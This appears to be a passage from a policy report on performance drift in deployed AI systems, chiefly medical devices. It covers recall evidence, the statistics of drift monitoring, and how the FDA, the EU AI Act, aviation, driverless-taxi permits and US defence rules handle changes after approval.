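*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) counted 182 recall events, about three per recalled device, and reports that the share of recalls within the first year is roughly double that for all 510(k) devices. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used the dataset from an earlier study, *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, so neither of those two independently confirms the other. The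 lists in the table also overlap heavily. Three more months of data can't fully explain the difference between 60 and 43 recalled devices, which probably reflects how each team matched devices to recalls.

Lee and colleagues estimate that 96.6% of devices get through their first year without a recall, 93.5% through three years and 91.8% through five. The risk of a first recall is therefore about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year in the next two and 0.9% a year in the two after that. This decline suggests that many recalled devices had a fault from the beginning, which early users exposed. If devices mostly failed because hospitals and patients gradually changed, the risk should rise with age. The evidence is only suggestive, because many of the devices were too new for long follow-up and the older ones may differ from the newer ones.

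Devices with weaker evidence were recalled more often. Ren and colleagues found that 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study had been recalled, compared with 2.6% of those with one. Of the 43 recalled devices, 17 had no such study, 13 had one, and the public documents were unclear for the other 13. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without clinical validation, after adjusting for company type, clearance year and medical specialty. Among recalled devices, the share without validation was 40% for private companies, 77.7% for established public companies and 96.9% for smaller public ones.

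The evidence doesn't establish that better tests would have prevented these recalls. After adjusting for other features of the devices, Ren and colleagues estimated that missing information about clinical studies raised the risk of recall by 39%, with a plausible range from a 16% reduction to a 252% increase. Hardware mattered more. Recalls affected 12.1% of devices that combined software with equipment, but 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can be recalled for a faulty part unrelated to its learned system.

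The recall categories also hide the kind of change that matters most for a learned system, a change in its inputs. Lee and colleagues attribute 109 of the 182 events to diagnostic or measurement errors, and only about two appear to fall under changes made after the device went on sale. But if a device gave wrong diagnoses because a hospital bought a new scanner, that would presumably count as a diagnostic error, and the category wouldn't show assessors the cause, which they would need to know.

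### How often do systems get worse?

Most models become less accurate if they go long enough without retraining, at least in experiments. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (2022), Vela, Sharp and colleagues trained four standard types of model on 32 datasets from health care, transport, finance and weather, then tested them on later data, deliberately without retraining them. Quality declined in 91% of cases. None of these models was in service, although articles about AI maintenance often quote the figure as the share of deployed models that decay. The 91% also does not show how many models became too inaccurate to use.

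A model can also get worse for one use and not another. Davis and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from the records of US veterans' hospitals and tested them on patients from the following nine years. All seven remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but they increasingly overestimated the risk. A hospital could have kept using one of these models for nine years to decide which patients to see first. But if it had treated everyone with a predicted risk above 10%, it would have treated more and more people unnecessarily. A readiness level that was still right for the first use would therefore have been wrong for the second.

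Some systems have worked well in many places. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann et al., 2025) followed 463,094 women at 12 sites in Germany's breast screening programme from July 2021 to February 2023. Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used an AI product, compared with 5.7 without it. They also called back slightly fewer women for more tests, 37.4 per 1,000 instead of 38.3. The radiologists chose when to use the product, which could have biased the comparison. But MASAI, a randomised trial of a different product in about 106,000 women in Sweden, also found more cancers with AI, 6.4 per 1,000 compared with 5.0.

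These results are strong evidence that a learned system can sometimes stay ready when it moves to a new setting. However, radiologists made the final decisions and could have corrected some of the software's mistakes, so the results do not show that its own accuracy stayed constant. An average over 12 sites can also hide poor performance at one of them. Screening is probably an unusually favourable setting, because clinics take the same standard views of women in a limited age range and check their machines regularly. Even so, the British product called back 48% of women, so one success in mammography does not guarantee another.

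### Failures that nobody reports

Published failures are a biased sample, because somebody had to notice each one and have a reason to report it. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing illegally, so the district could count Waymo's violations. A district without cameras would have found fewer, even if the cars drove the same way. The University of Michigan had researchers who could test Epic's model and report that it performed poorly. Many of the hundreds of other hospitals that used it probably never checked.

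Recall statistics also miss some failures. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that manufacturers did not label as recalls, so their count would omit a faulty model that a company quietly fixed. It may also omit a device that slowly becomes less accurate, because detecting the decline requires collecting correct diagnoses after release. Few companies seem to do this. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, researchers had tested only three of the FDA-cleared devices for whether they improve patients' health.

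Successes can be over-reported too. Hospitals that take part in trials tend to have better equipment and more support than average, and developers have little reason to publicise sites where their products did badly.

The bias also affects how common each cause of failure appears. Anyone watching can see a taxi drive into roadworks, but a slow drift in a risk score is very hard to notice. Suppose 100 systems fail because nobody tested them for the way they were used, and another 100 fail because their inputs gradually change. If people report half of the first group and 5% of the second, the public record will contain 50 cases of inadequate testing and five of gradual change, so inadequate testing will look ten times as common even though the two causes were equally frequent.

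## Can monitoring show that a rating no longer holds?

Monitoring can show that a learned system's rating no longer holds, but the evidence usually comes late or is hard to interpret. Checking the system's outputs against true outcomes measures accuracy directly, but it can take months to confirm a moderate decline. Monitoring the inputs can raise an alarm within days, though the alarm doesn't show whether the system has become less accurate.

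Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will develop a blood clot. The model assesses 100 patients a day, and 2% of them will develop one. In the original tests, the model flagged 90% of the patients who went on to have a clot (90% sensitivity).

### Logging and comparing the inputs

The hospital first has to record the model's inputs and outputs. Even a simple count of how often the model runs can reveal a failure. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Mayo Clinic monitors 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. The weekly count fell to zero for two of them. In one case, somebody had changed the description attached to a type of scan, so those scans no longer reached the algorithm.

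The hospital also has to keep its records long enough. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a monitoring platform for two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital trusts. The platform deleted raw data after 30 days. The researchers collected one trust's data too late, so they could report on inputs and outputs only for the other trust.

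Next, the hospital compares recent inputs with a reference sample, such as the patients in the original tests. One common measure is the population stability index (PSI), which divides an input such as age into bands. If *p*ᵢ is the share of reference patients in band *i* and *q*ᵢ is the share of recent patients in it, then

PSI = Σᵢ (*q*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) × ln(*q*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ).

The index is 0 when the shares match. If half of the reference patients were over 65 and three-quarters of this month's patients are, the index is 0.27, above the usual alarm threshold of 0.2.

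The population stability index (PSI) can rise by chance when samples are small. With ten bands and 50 recent patients, it averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with no change in the data, so every alarm was false. With 50 records a day, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it raised one on an average of 1.6 days.

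Singh also tried the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It raised a false alarm on less than one day in 30 and detected the largest shift on up to 90% of days. This false-alarm rate is suspiciously low, because a single test at the 5% level should produce about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days.

### Alarms about harmless changes

Even when monitoring correctly detects a shift in a model's inputs, the shift may not justify lowering the model's rating. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services uses to choose chronically ill patients for nursing follow-up. In mid-2023, Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in the results of one blood test. The researchers suggest that a similar shift in a more important input could have affected the model's predictions.

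Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) measured how far alarms and harm can diverge in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* They altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, such as blurring or brightening them, and gave them to two classifiers. A monitor that compared the classifiers' internal representations, the numbers a network computes from an image before its final scores, raised an alarm in 97% of the tests. A second monitor, which compared the final scores, raised an alarm in 52%. On unaltered images, both had false-alarm rates of 3 to 7%.

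The researchers then changed the representations in ways that could not affect the answers. The final scores are *Wh* + *b*, where *h* is the representation and *W* and *b* are fixed, so adding any *δ* to *h* for which *Wδ* = 0 leaves every score the same. The first monitor raised an alarm for all six such changes, and the second for none. A rule that lowered the rating after each alarm from the first monitor would have downgraded classifiers whose answers had not changed.

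Both classifiers were less accurate than the researchers had required in advance, but two more accurate ones showed the same pattern. Monitoring the final scores is also an incomplete solution, because the best predictor of harm depended on how the researchers measured harm.

Badea and colleagues could calculate detection rates because they made the changes themselves. In a working hospital, nobody has a complete list of the real changes, so studies of real records give less complete evidence. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested a monitor on past records from seven Toronto hospitals, using a model that predicts deaths in hospital. The monitor detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests. These changes reduced the model's AUC, a measure of how well it ranks patients by risk, by 0.12 for patients with respiratory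 disease. The monitor did not detect an upgrade to a third blood test at two other hospitals. It found no shift for the COVID-19 pandemic as a whole, but it found one in April 2020 when the researchers looked at 14 days at a time.

### Changes that no input test can find

Suppose the hospital starts counting small clots that its doctors used to ignore. This changes the correct answers without changing the inputs, as with the newsletter in the spam filter example. A test that uses only the inputs is therefore just as likely to raise an alarm after the change as before. If its false-alarm rate is 5%, it will still raise an alarm 5% of the time, however many patients the hospital adds. Monitoring the model's outputs doesn't help either, because they depend only on the inputs.

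Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, added artificial changes to seven real datasets and ranked 14 detectors. One detector that used only the inputs came first on every dataset when the researchers abruptly rearranged the input columns, but its average rank was 13.1 when they abruptly changed the correct answers for one class. Most detectors did worse when a change was gradual.

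Methods that estimate accuracy without true outcomes have the same limitation. The simplest method uses the model's own confidence. If the model gives 100 answers with 90% confidence, about 90 should be right, provided its confidence is still trustworthy. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) explains that nobody can accurately estimate how far accuracy has declined without some assumption of this kind.

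Another method compares the model's answers with those of other models. In *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (2025), Fang, Johnston and colleagues trained five models to check a commercial product that looks for bleeding in the brain. The product was wrong on 592 of 2,919 scans. At least one of the five models disagreed with it on 454 of these (77%), but also on 36% of the scans that the product got right. Stricter thresholds reduced the false-alarm rate to between 0.14% and 1.4%. All five models gave the same wrong answer as the product on the other 138 errors, so no threshold would have caught them.

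### Waiting for true outcomes

The most direct check is to wait to see which patients develop clots, then compare those outcomes with the logged predictions that Lavin and colleagues require at level 9 of MLTRL.

Suppose the model's sensitivity falls from 90% to 85%. The hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting this, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of true cases it needs is about

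*n* = [(1.645 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.842 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) / (0.90 − 0.85)]² ≈ 252.

The value 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate, and 0.842 sets the chance of detection. Larger falls require far fewer cases.

| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | True cases needed | Time at two cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | About 250 | Four months |
| 80% | About 70 | Five weeks |
| 70% | About 20 | Ten days |

Over those four months, the model would miss about 38 clots instead of 25.

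Four months is an optimistic estimate for two reasons. The calculation assumes that the original 90% is exact, but that figure also came from a sample. If both samples were the same size, each would need about 540 cases, and the new one would take nine months to collect. The calculation also assumes that the hospital learns each outcome immediately. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in a large health care organisation for 18 to 24 months. Outcomes took one to three days to arrive for a system that predicts when patients will deteriorate, but two to eight weeks for one that supports diagnosis.

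All four systems got worse, although nobody had changed them. In two of them, the AUC fell by only 0.01 in the first six months, but the predicted risks had already become noticeably less accurate. Missing inputs, which staff can count without waiting for outcomes, tended to increase before or alongside the decline. The count is therefore a promising early warning, but Kopanitsa does not report how often it would have raised a false alarm.

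A rule for lowering a level must also specify which measure of performance counts. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examined a score used across the US veterans' health system to flag the 10% of patients most likely to be hospitalized or die within 90 days. Between the 2016 and 2020 scores, the share of flagged patients who were hospitalized or died fell from 18.3% to 14.3%, but sensitivity, the share of all patients with those outcomes who had been flagged, stayed at about 48%.

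As in the earlier screening example, most of the fall occurred because the share of all patients who went into hospital or died dropped from 3.8% to 3.0%. A rule based on correct flags could have lowered the score's readiness level, but a rule based on sensitivity would not have changed it.

### When treatment changes the outcomes

Doctors act on a model's predictions, which can make a good model look bad. Suppose 100 patients would develop clots without treatment, and the model flags 90 of them. Doctors give the flagged patients a drug that prevents half of their clots. The hospital then records 45 clots in flagged patients and 10 in the others. It would wrongly conclude that the model's sensitivity had fallen from 90% to 82% (45/55), because the drug prevented 45 clots that the model had correctly predicted.

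The error can also go the other way. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 85%, no treatment prevents any clots, and doctors scan only the flagged patients. Of every 100 clots, they find all 85 in the flagged patients but only half of the 15 in the others. Sensitivity then appears to be 85/92.5, or 92%, which hides the decline.

Doctors' judgements can also become a weaker check on a product as the doctors get used to it. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each trust to accept or reject the AI's findings on 180 X-rays over three months. Agreement with the AI stayed stable at one trust but rose at the other. The researchers see the rise as a possible sign of over-reliance, though the readers may also have learned when the AI was right. Lavin and colleagues were concerned that pathologists using the brain tissue system described earlier might start to choose slides they found difficult,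 which would change the system's inputs.

One remedy is to check some patients at random, whatever the model predicts. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests having radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays that AI has reported as normal. This check is independent, but slow when the disease is rare. If the hospital scanned a random 10% of unflagged patients for clots, it would find a missed case about every 50 days with a model sensitivity of 90%, and every 33 days with 85%.

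### How many hospitals monitor their models

According to *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, only 58.1% of the American hospitals that used machine learning in 2024 monitored their models after introducing them. More of them, 70.7%, had evaluated accuracy, up from 62.6% the year before. These figures come from the hospitals' own answers and don't show whether their checks could detect a five-point fall in sensitivity. Even the Mayo Clinic, which put the first of its 17 algorithms into full use in 2019, began monitoring them in earnest only in 2024.

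### What a rule for lowering levels could do

A rule that lowers a level after every input alarm would often be wrong, but less sensitive detectors can miss harmful changes. *What Changed?* (2026) adjusted several detectors until they raised no false alarms on unchanging artificial data. One then missed every change of one harmful type, and another missed 60% of those changes. Automatic retraining is also risky. In simulations for *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026), where each alarm reset the model, more false alarms made performance worse in nearly all cases.

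A more sensible rule would mark a readiness level as "unconfirmed" after an input alarm, and lower it only if outcomes showed a decline. The hospital could still limit what it used the model for in the meantime. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) similarly proposes that when a detector signals a change but there are too few confirmed outcomes, or performance has not fallen far enough, the system should alert staff and monitor more closely instead of retraining.

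Hospitals could get an answer sooner by pooling their outcomes. Six hospitals of the same size would collect 250 cases in three weeks. Pooling would work well for detecting a fault in an update they had all installed, but the average could hide a problem at one hospital.

Even with 250 cases, the test has a one-in-five chance of missing a fall in sensitivity to 85%, so the lack of an alarm is weak evidence that the readiness level still holds. A stricter rule would lower the level unless recent outcomes showed that sensitivity was above 85%. If sensitivity were still 90%, the hospital would need about 280 cases to have an 80% chance of meeting this rule, and collecting them would take nearly five months. A clinic that assessed ten patients a day would need almost four years, so it could not keep the level up to date from its own outcomes.

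## What do regulators require beyond a one-time approval?

Regulators usually require a new review when a company makes an important change to a learned system. They seldom require one when only the system's users or surroundings change. Some instead require the company to monitor the system and fix it if it stops performing well enough, so the approval stands until somebody notices a problem.

An approval is not a readiness level, but both can go out of date in the same ways. The table compares five regimes.

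| Regime | What the approval covers | Conditions | What triggers a new review | Who monitors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medical devices | A device and, if the company wants, a plan for specific later changes | The stated medical use | An important change outside the plan | The manufacturer |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | A system that meets the Act's requirements | The intended purpose | A "substantial modification" | The company that supplies the system, helped by its users |
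| European aviation | The design of an aircraft or its equipment | Stated operating conditions | A change to the design | The company that holds the approval |
| Driverless taxis in California | A company's service | The operational design domain | A request to extend the domain, or signs of unreasonable risk | The company and the state |
| US defence | A programme's move into full development | At least a relevant environment | A later purchasing decision, or a change to an autonomous weapon | The programme's managers and military testers |

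### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA normally requires a new application when a manufacturer changes a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. Developers often want to retrain learned systems, and filing a new application each time would be slow. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review specified future changes together with the original device.

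According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan lists the changes a manufacturer intends to make, sets out how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. The FDA issued the current version of this guidance in August 2025. Manufacturers still need no new application for changes that the plan covers, according to Brown and Szewczyk's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (2025). An international forum of device regulators has since posted its own guidance to bring national rules on such plans closer together, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026).

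A plan can cover retraining on new data from the same kind of patients, accepting images from another make of scanner, or extending use to a subgroup for which there was too little data before. The brain tissue system described earlier would need retraining after a change of scanner, and a plan would let its developers agree with the FDA beforehand on the tests the retrained model must pass. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes, and none may alter the device's intended use.

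The manufacturer sets the pass marks in advance and compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one. The comparison with the original matters because small losses add up. If a plan only required each version to come within one percentage point of the last, a model that caught 90% of cases could fall to 85% after five updates without failing a test.

If a retrained model misses its pass mark, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Releasing it anyway would generally make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA could respond with a seizure or an injunction. The FDA does not intend to review changes again if they were made according to the plan, even when the manufacturer later applies to make others.

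The FDA also wants test data that generally come from several sites not used for training data. The plan should explain how newer data will supplement or replace older data so that the results represent current patients. A manufacturer that retrains its model under a plan therefore has to test it on data that represent current patients, while a manufacturer that doesn't change its model may not have to.

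### The EU's rules on modification and monitoring

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include software that sorts job applicants and many AI medical devices. The provider is the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against requirements on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists directly, such as hiring, the provider does the assessment itself.

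These requirements do not apply yet. An EU regulation of July 2026 (EUR-Lex) postponed them because the standards and national authorities they depend on were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products, including medical devices, that certain other EU safety laws cover.

Once the requirements apply, a provider will need a new assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act as adopted in 2024 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. A provider can therefore include planned retraining in the original assessment, much as a manufacturer can in the United States.

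Between changes to a system, the Act goes further than the FDA's guidance. Providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its life, to check that it still meets the requirements. Organisations that use the system must monitor it too. If they have reason to think it presents a serious risk, they must tell the provider and suspend its use. A provider with reason to think that its system no longer complies must correct it, withdraw it or switch it off.

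The provider describes its monitoring in a plan that is part of the system's technical documentation. The original Act required the European Commission to set a mandatory template for these plans. The EUR-Lex text of the amendment makes the template voluntary and gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish it, three months before the earlier of the two start dates.

A provider that lawfully sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the start date can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

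### A model that is retrained and then left alone

Suppose a company sells the blood clot model from the earlier example in both the United States and the EU, and the EU requirements already apply to it. The company's change plan allows retraining if the new version catches at least 90% of clots in tests at several hospitals. The company retrains the model, and the new version catches 96% of clots in patients under 75 and 81% in older patients. A third of the clots in the tests are in older patients, so the overall sensitivity is

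⅔ × 96% + ⅓ × 81% = 91%.

The new version passes. In the United States, the company can release it without a new application, but it must document the change and should tell users. In the EU, the company needs no new assessment if it planned for this retraining in the original one.

One hospital then opens a ward for elderly patients, and two-thirds of its clots now occur in people aged 75 or over. The model has not changed, but its sensitivity at that hospital falls to ⅓ × 96% + ⅔ × 81% = 86%. Under its plan, the company could not have released a retrained version with that sensitivity, but the hospital can keep using the existing one.

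| | The company retrains the model as planned | The hospital's patients get older |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, with a change plan | No new application, but the model must pass the tests in the plan | No new application, and no new test unless the company has committed to one |
| EU AI Act | No new assessment | No new assessment, but the company must monitor the model and correct it if it no longer complies |
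| EU AI Act, model exempt because of earlier sales | The Act may start to apply | The Act still does not apply |

The FDA's rule on new applications concerns changes to the device, and here only the hospital's patients have changed. A careful company could build in some protection, since the FDA mentions a shift in the data as one possible trigger for retraining and says that plans should cover monitoring in real use where it applies. But this trigger would lead to an update, not a review of whether the hospital should keep using the model in the meantime. American manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, but doctors may not connect a missed clot with the software.

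The duty to monitor under EU law covers the change in patients, but any response depends on whether somebody notices the change and how they interpret it. The Act requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" and consistent performance throughout a system's life. It sets no minimum sensitivity, so it is unclear whether a fall from 91% to 86% would breach it. The company could also miss the fall, because if it pools results from 50 hospitals of the same size and only one has changed, average sensitivity drops by just 0.1 percentage points.

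Because the Act exempts older systems, a private hospital in 2031 could buy a model that a company first sold in 2027 and use it on much older patients without bringing the model under the Act. Retraining the model to suit those patients might bring it under the Act, if the retraining counted as a significant design change. The company would therefore have a reason to leave a worse model in place. EU medical device law has its own rules on following up products after sale, so the model would still be subject to some oversight.

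The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) recognises that an unchanged device can perform worse when patients, clinical practice or data inputs change. It notes that many devices are evaluated mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". The FDA asked what should trigger a closer evaluation and how companies define a decline in performance, so it evidently had not settled either question. It stated that the request was not a proposal to change policy.

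In August 2026, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and again asked for views on monitoring after release. *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the paper drew more than 500 comments with conflicting advice. Neither the request nor the discussion paper requires manufacturers to retest an unchanged device when its patients change.

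### Aircraft and driverless cars

Aviation regulators approve a design for stated operating conditions, and most changes to the design or the conditions need some form of approval. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) applied this approach to machine learning in a 2024 concept paper. The paper covers models that developers freeze before approval and excludes models that keep learning in flight. A retrained model would therefore be a change to the design. Under Europe's broader aviation rules, an approved design company can often approve minor changes itself, but major ones generally need EASA's approval.

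EASA's concept paper also covers frozen models in new conditions. EASA asks the developer to define an operational design domain for the learned component and to check in operation that the inputs stay within it. The developer should also plan which data to record in service and use them to check that the design assumptions still hold. These checks come closer than the FDA's plans to making a change in the inputs a reason to re-examine the evidence. However, the paper is guidance, which EASA began to turn into more formal specifications with a proposal in November 2025.

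The AI Act affects aviation only indirectly. Under the EUR-Lex text of the 2026 amendment, the Commission must take the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes aviation rules on AI safety components. For machinery, the Commission must carry over both those requirements and the articles on post-market monitoring and incident reports. The aviation provisions do not mention those two articles, so aviation's own safety rules will have to provide most of the monitoring of AI in aircraft.

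California's permits for driverless taxis also depend on an operational design domain. The company names the conditions in which its cars will drive themselves, such as types of road, speeds and weather, and certifies that the cars cannot drive themselves in any others. It needs permission to add freeways or another city. A permit is therefore tied to particular places and conditions far more closely than an ordinary readiness level is.

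But a domain normally lists which conditions are allowed, not how often each occurs. Waymo's taxis were still on approved streets during the San Francisco power cut. A domain for the blood clot model might likewise be "adult hospital patients", which would include the new elderly ward.

The company could write a better domain for the clot model because it tested the two age groups separately. If *s* is the share of clots that occur in older patients, the model's sensitivity is 96% − 15*s* percentage points, which is at least 90% when *s* is at most 40%. The company could make that 40% limit a condition of use, and a hospital could estimate *s* from its patients' ages and the usual clot rate in each group. The hospital would then know soon after opening the ward that the test evidence no longer covered its patients. The condition would not detect a problem unrelated to age, such as a new blood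 test that the model handles incorrectly.

### Readiness levels in American defence

Readiness levels have more legal force in American defence than in the other regimes. The National Academies' *Integration Readiness Levels* (2024) records a workshop on whether the Army should also rate how well technologies fit together. Robert Larino, a policy director at the Department of Defense, said that technology readiness levels are in the law and are "kind of a gate". James Thomsen, a workshop organiser, called them an "up-down vote" on which money and careers depend. NASA's Steven Hirshorn argued that managers should use the levels to describe risk, not to make go or no-go decisions.

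This gate comes before full development, so it can't show whether a learned system still works years later. Jane Pinelis, another organiser, asked whether integration levels might change while a system is in service, since the military constantly updates its systems. Brian Sauser, who developed the integration scale, replied that the measurements would have to be as dynamic as the environments the systems enter. Nobody at the workshop presented a procedure for making them so.

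The panel on AI found the existing integration levels of little use. Scott Fisher, who led integration work on Project Maven, a military programme for analysing images with AI, said the generic levels "do not help at all" and wanted separate ones for particular kinds of AI work. Captain Xavier Lugo, who led the department's task force on generative AI, said a major difficulty is deciding what "good enough" means. The participants gave personal opinions, but Fisher and Lugo had both run large AI projects for the military.

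The department has separate testing rules for AI. Its 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires new tests if a weapon's operating state changes, for example through machine learning. In December 2024 it added a manual for AI-enabled and autonomous systems on operational tests, in which military users try a system under realistic conditions. The directive's rule works well for a retrained model. But if an enemy starts to use new camouflage, a target recogniser can become less accurate without any change in its operating state, so the rule would not require new tests.

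The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes that the department test AI models on standard tasks before it awards a contract and again after deployment. The tests would reflect the conditions that particular military commands face, and a central repository would store the results. The proposal would add $10 million to an existing $10 million budget for testing and research. The document is a policy memo by one fellow, not official guidance.

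Repeated benchmarking would detect new camouflage only if testers kept adding recent, correctly labelled images from the field. A fixed benchmark would give an unchanged model roughly the same score every year, whatever the enemy did, so it would mainly detect changes a supplier had made to the model. In its proposal, the Federation stresses realistic conditions but does not say how often testers should refresh the tasks. It acknowledges that there is no consensus on how often to repeat the tests and recommends that the department study this.

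### What critics say about the costs

Engineers at the National Academies workshop complained about paperwork. Richard Overstreet, who develops atomic clocks at Microchip, said that for an engineer a formal integration scale "is time spent not getting stuff done". Allen Farrington of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory called it a tax on laboratory work, and added that requiring a particular readiness level at a review limits how much new technology gets into missions. Earlier, Sauser had argued that the burden should be minimal if assessors use documents that engineers already produce. That is plausible for test reports written during development, but less so for monitoring in service, because somebody has to collect true outcomes that the hospital or the army might not otherwise record.

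Companies also worry that strict rules will delay useful products. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), a letter from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that a framework badly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access and discourage investment. The Chamber is a business lobby, but it supports the FDA's idea of grading devices by how independently they act and how much harm a wrong output could do. Graded rules would let the FDA require more frequent checks for software that orders treatment than for software that only gives patients information.

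Change control plans partly address the complaint about delay, because a company submits one application instead of a series. They help less with improvements that nobody foresaw. A company that thinks of a better method a year after approval may have to submit a new application, and it usually has to do the same to change the plan. The FDA says that more comprehensive testing can support a broader set of planned changes, so a company can gain some flexibility by testing more at the start.

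The EU has already accepted part of the argument about cost. The EUR-Lex text justifies the new dates partly by the risk that compliance costs could rise significantly, and defends the voluntary monitoring template as more flexible for companies. But two providers may monitor similar products differently, which would make it harder for a hospital to compare the products.

Vague triggers are harder to defend because they leave the decision to companies with a commercial interest in finding that a change is not significant. A manufacturer has to judge whether a change "could significantly affect" safety, and an EU provider has to judge whether a design change is significant. The FDA replies that companies can ask its reviewers before they act, which helps with planned updates but not with a gradual change in the patient population that the company has not noticed.

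A numerical trigger would be clearer, for example a new review whenever sensitivity falls below 88%. But small hospitals see too few clots to measure sensitivity that precisely. A fixed renewal date would avoid that problem because nobody would have to detect a change first. It would also give companies less reason to leave an old model alone, since they would have to produce recent evidence whether or not they had retrained it. But they would have to do so for every product, including the many that still worked well.
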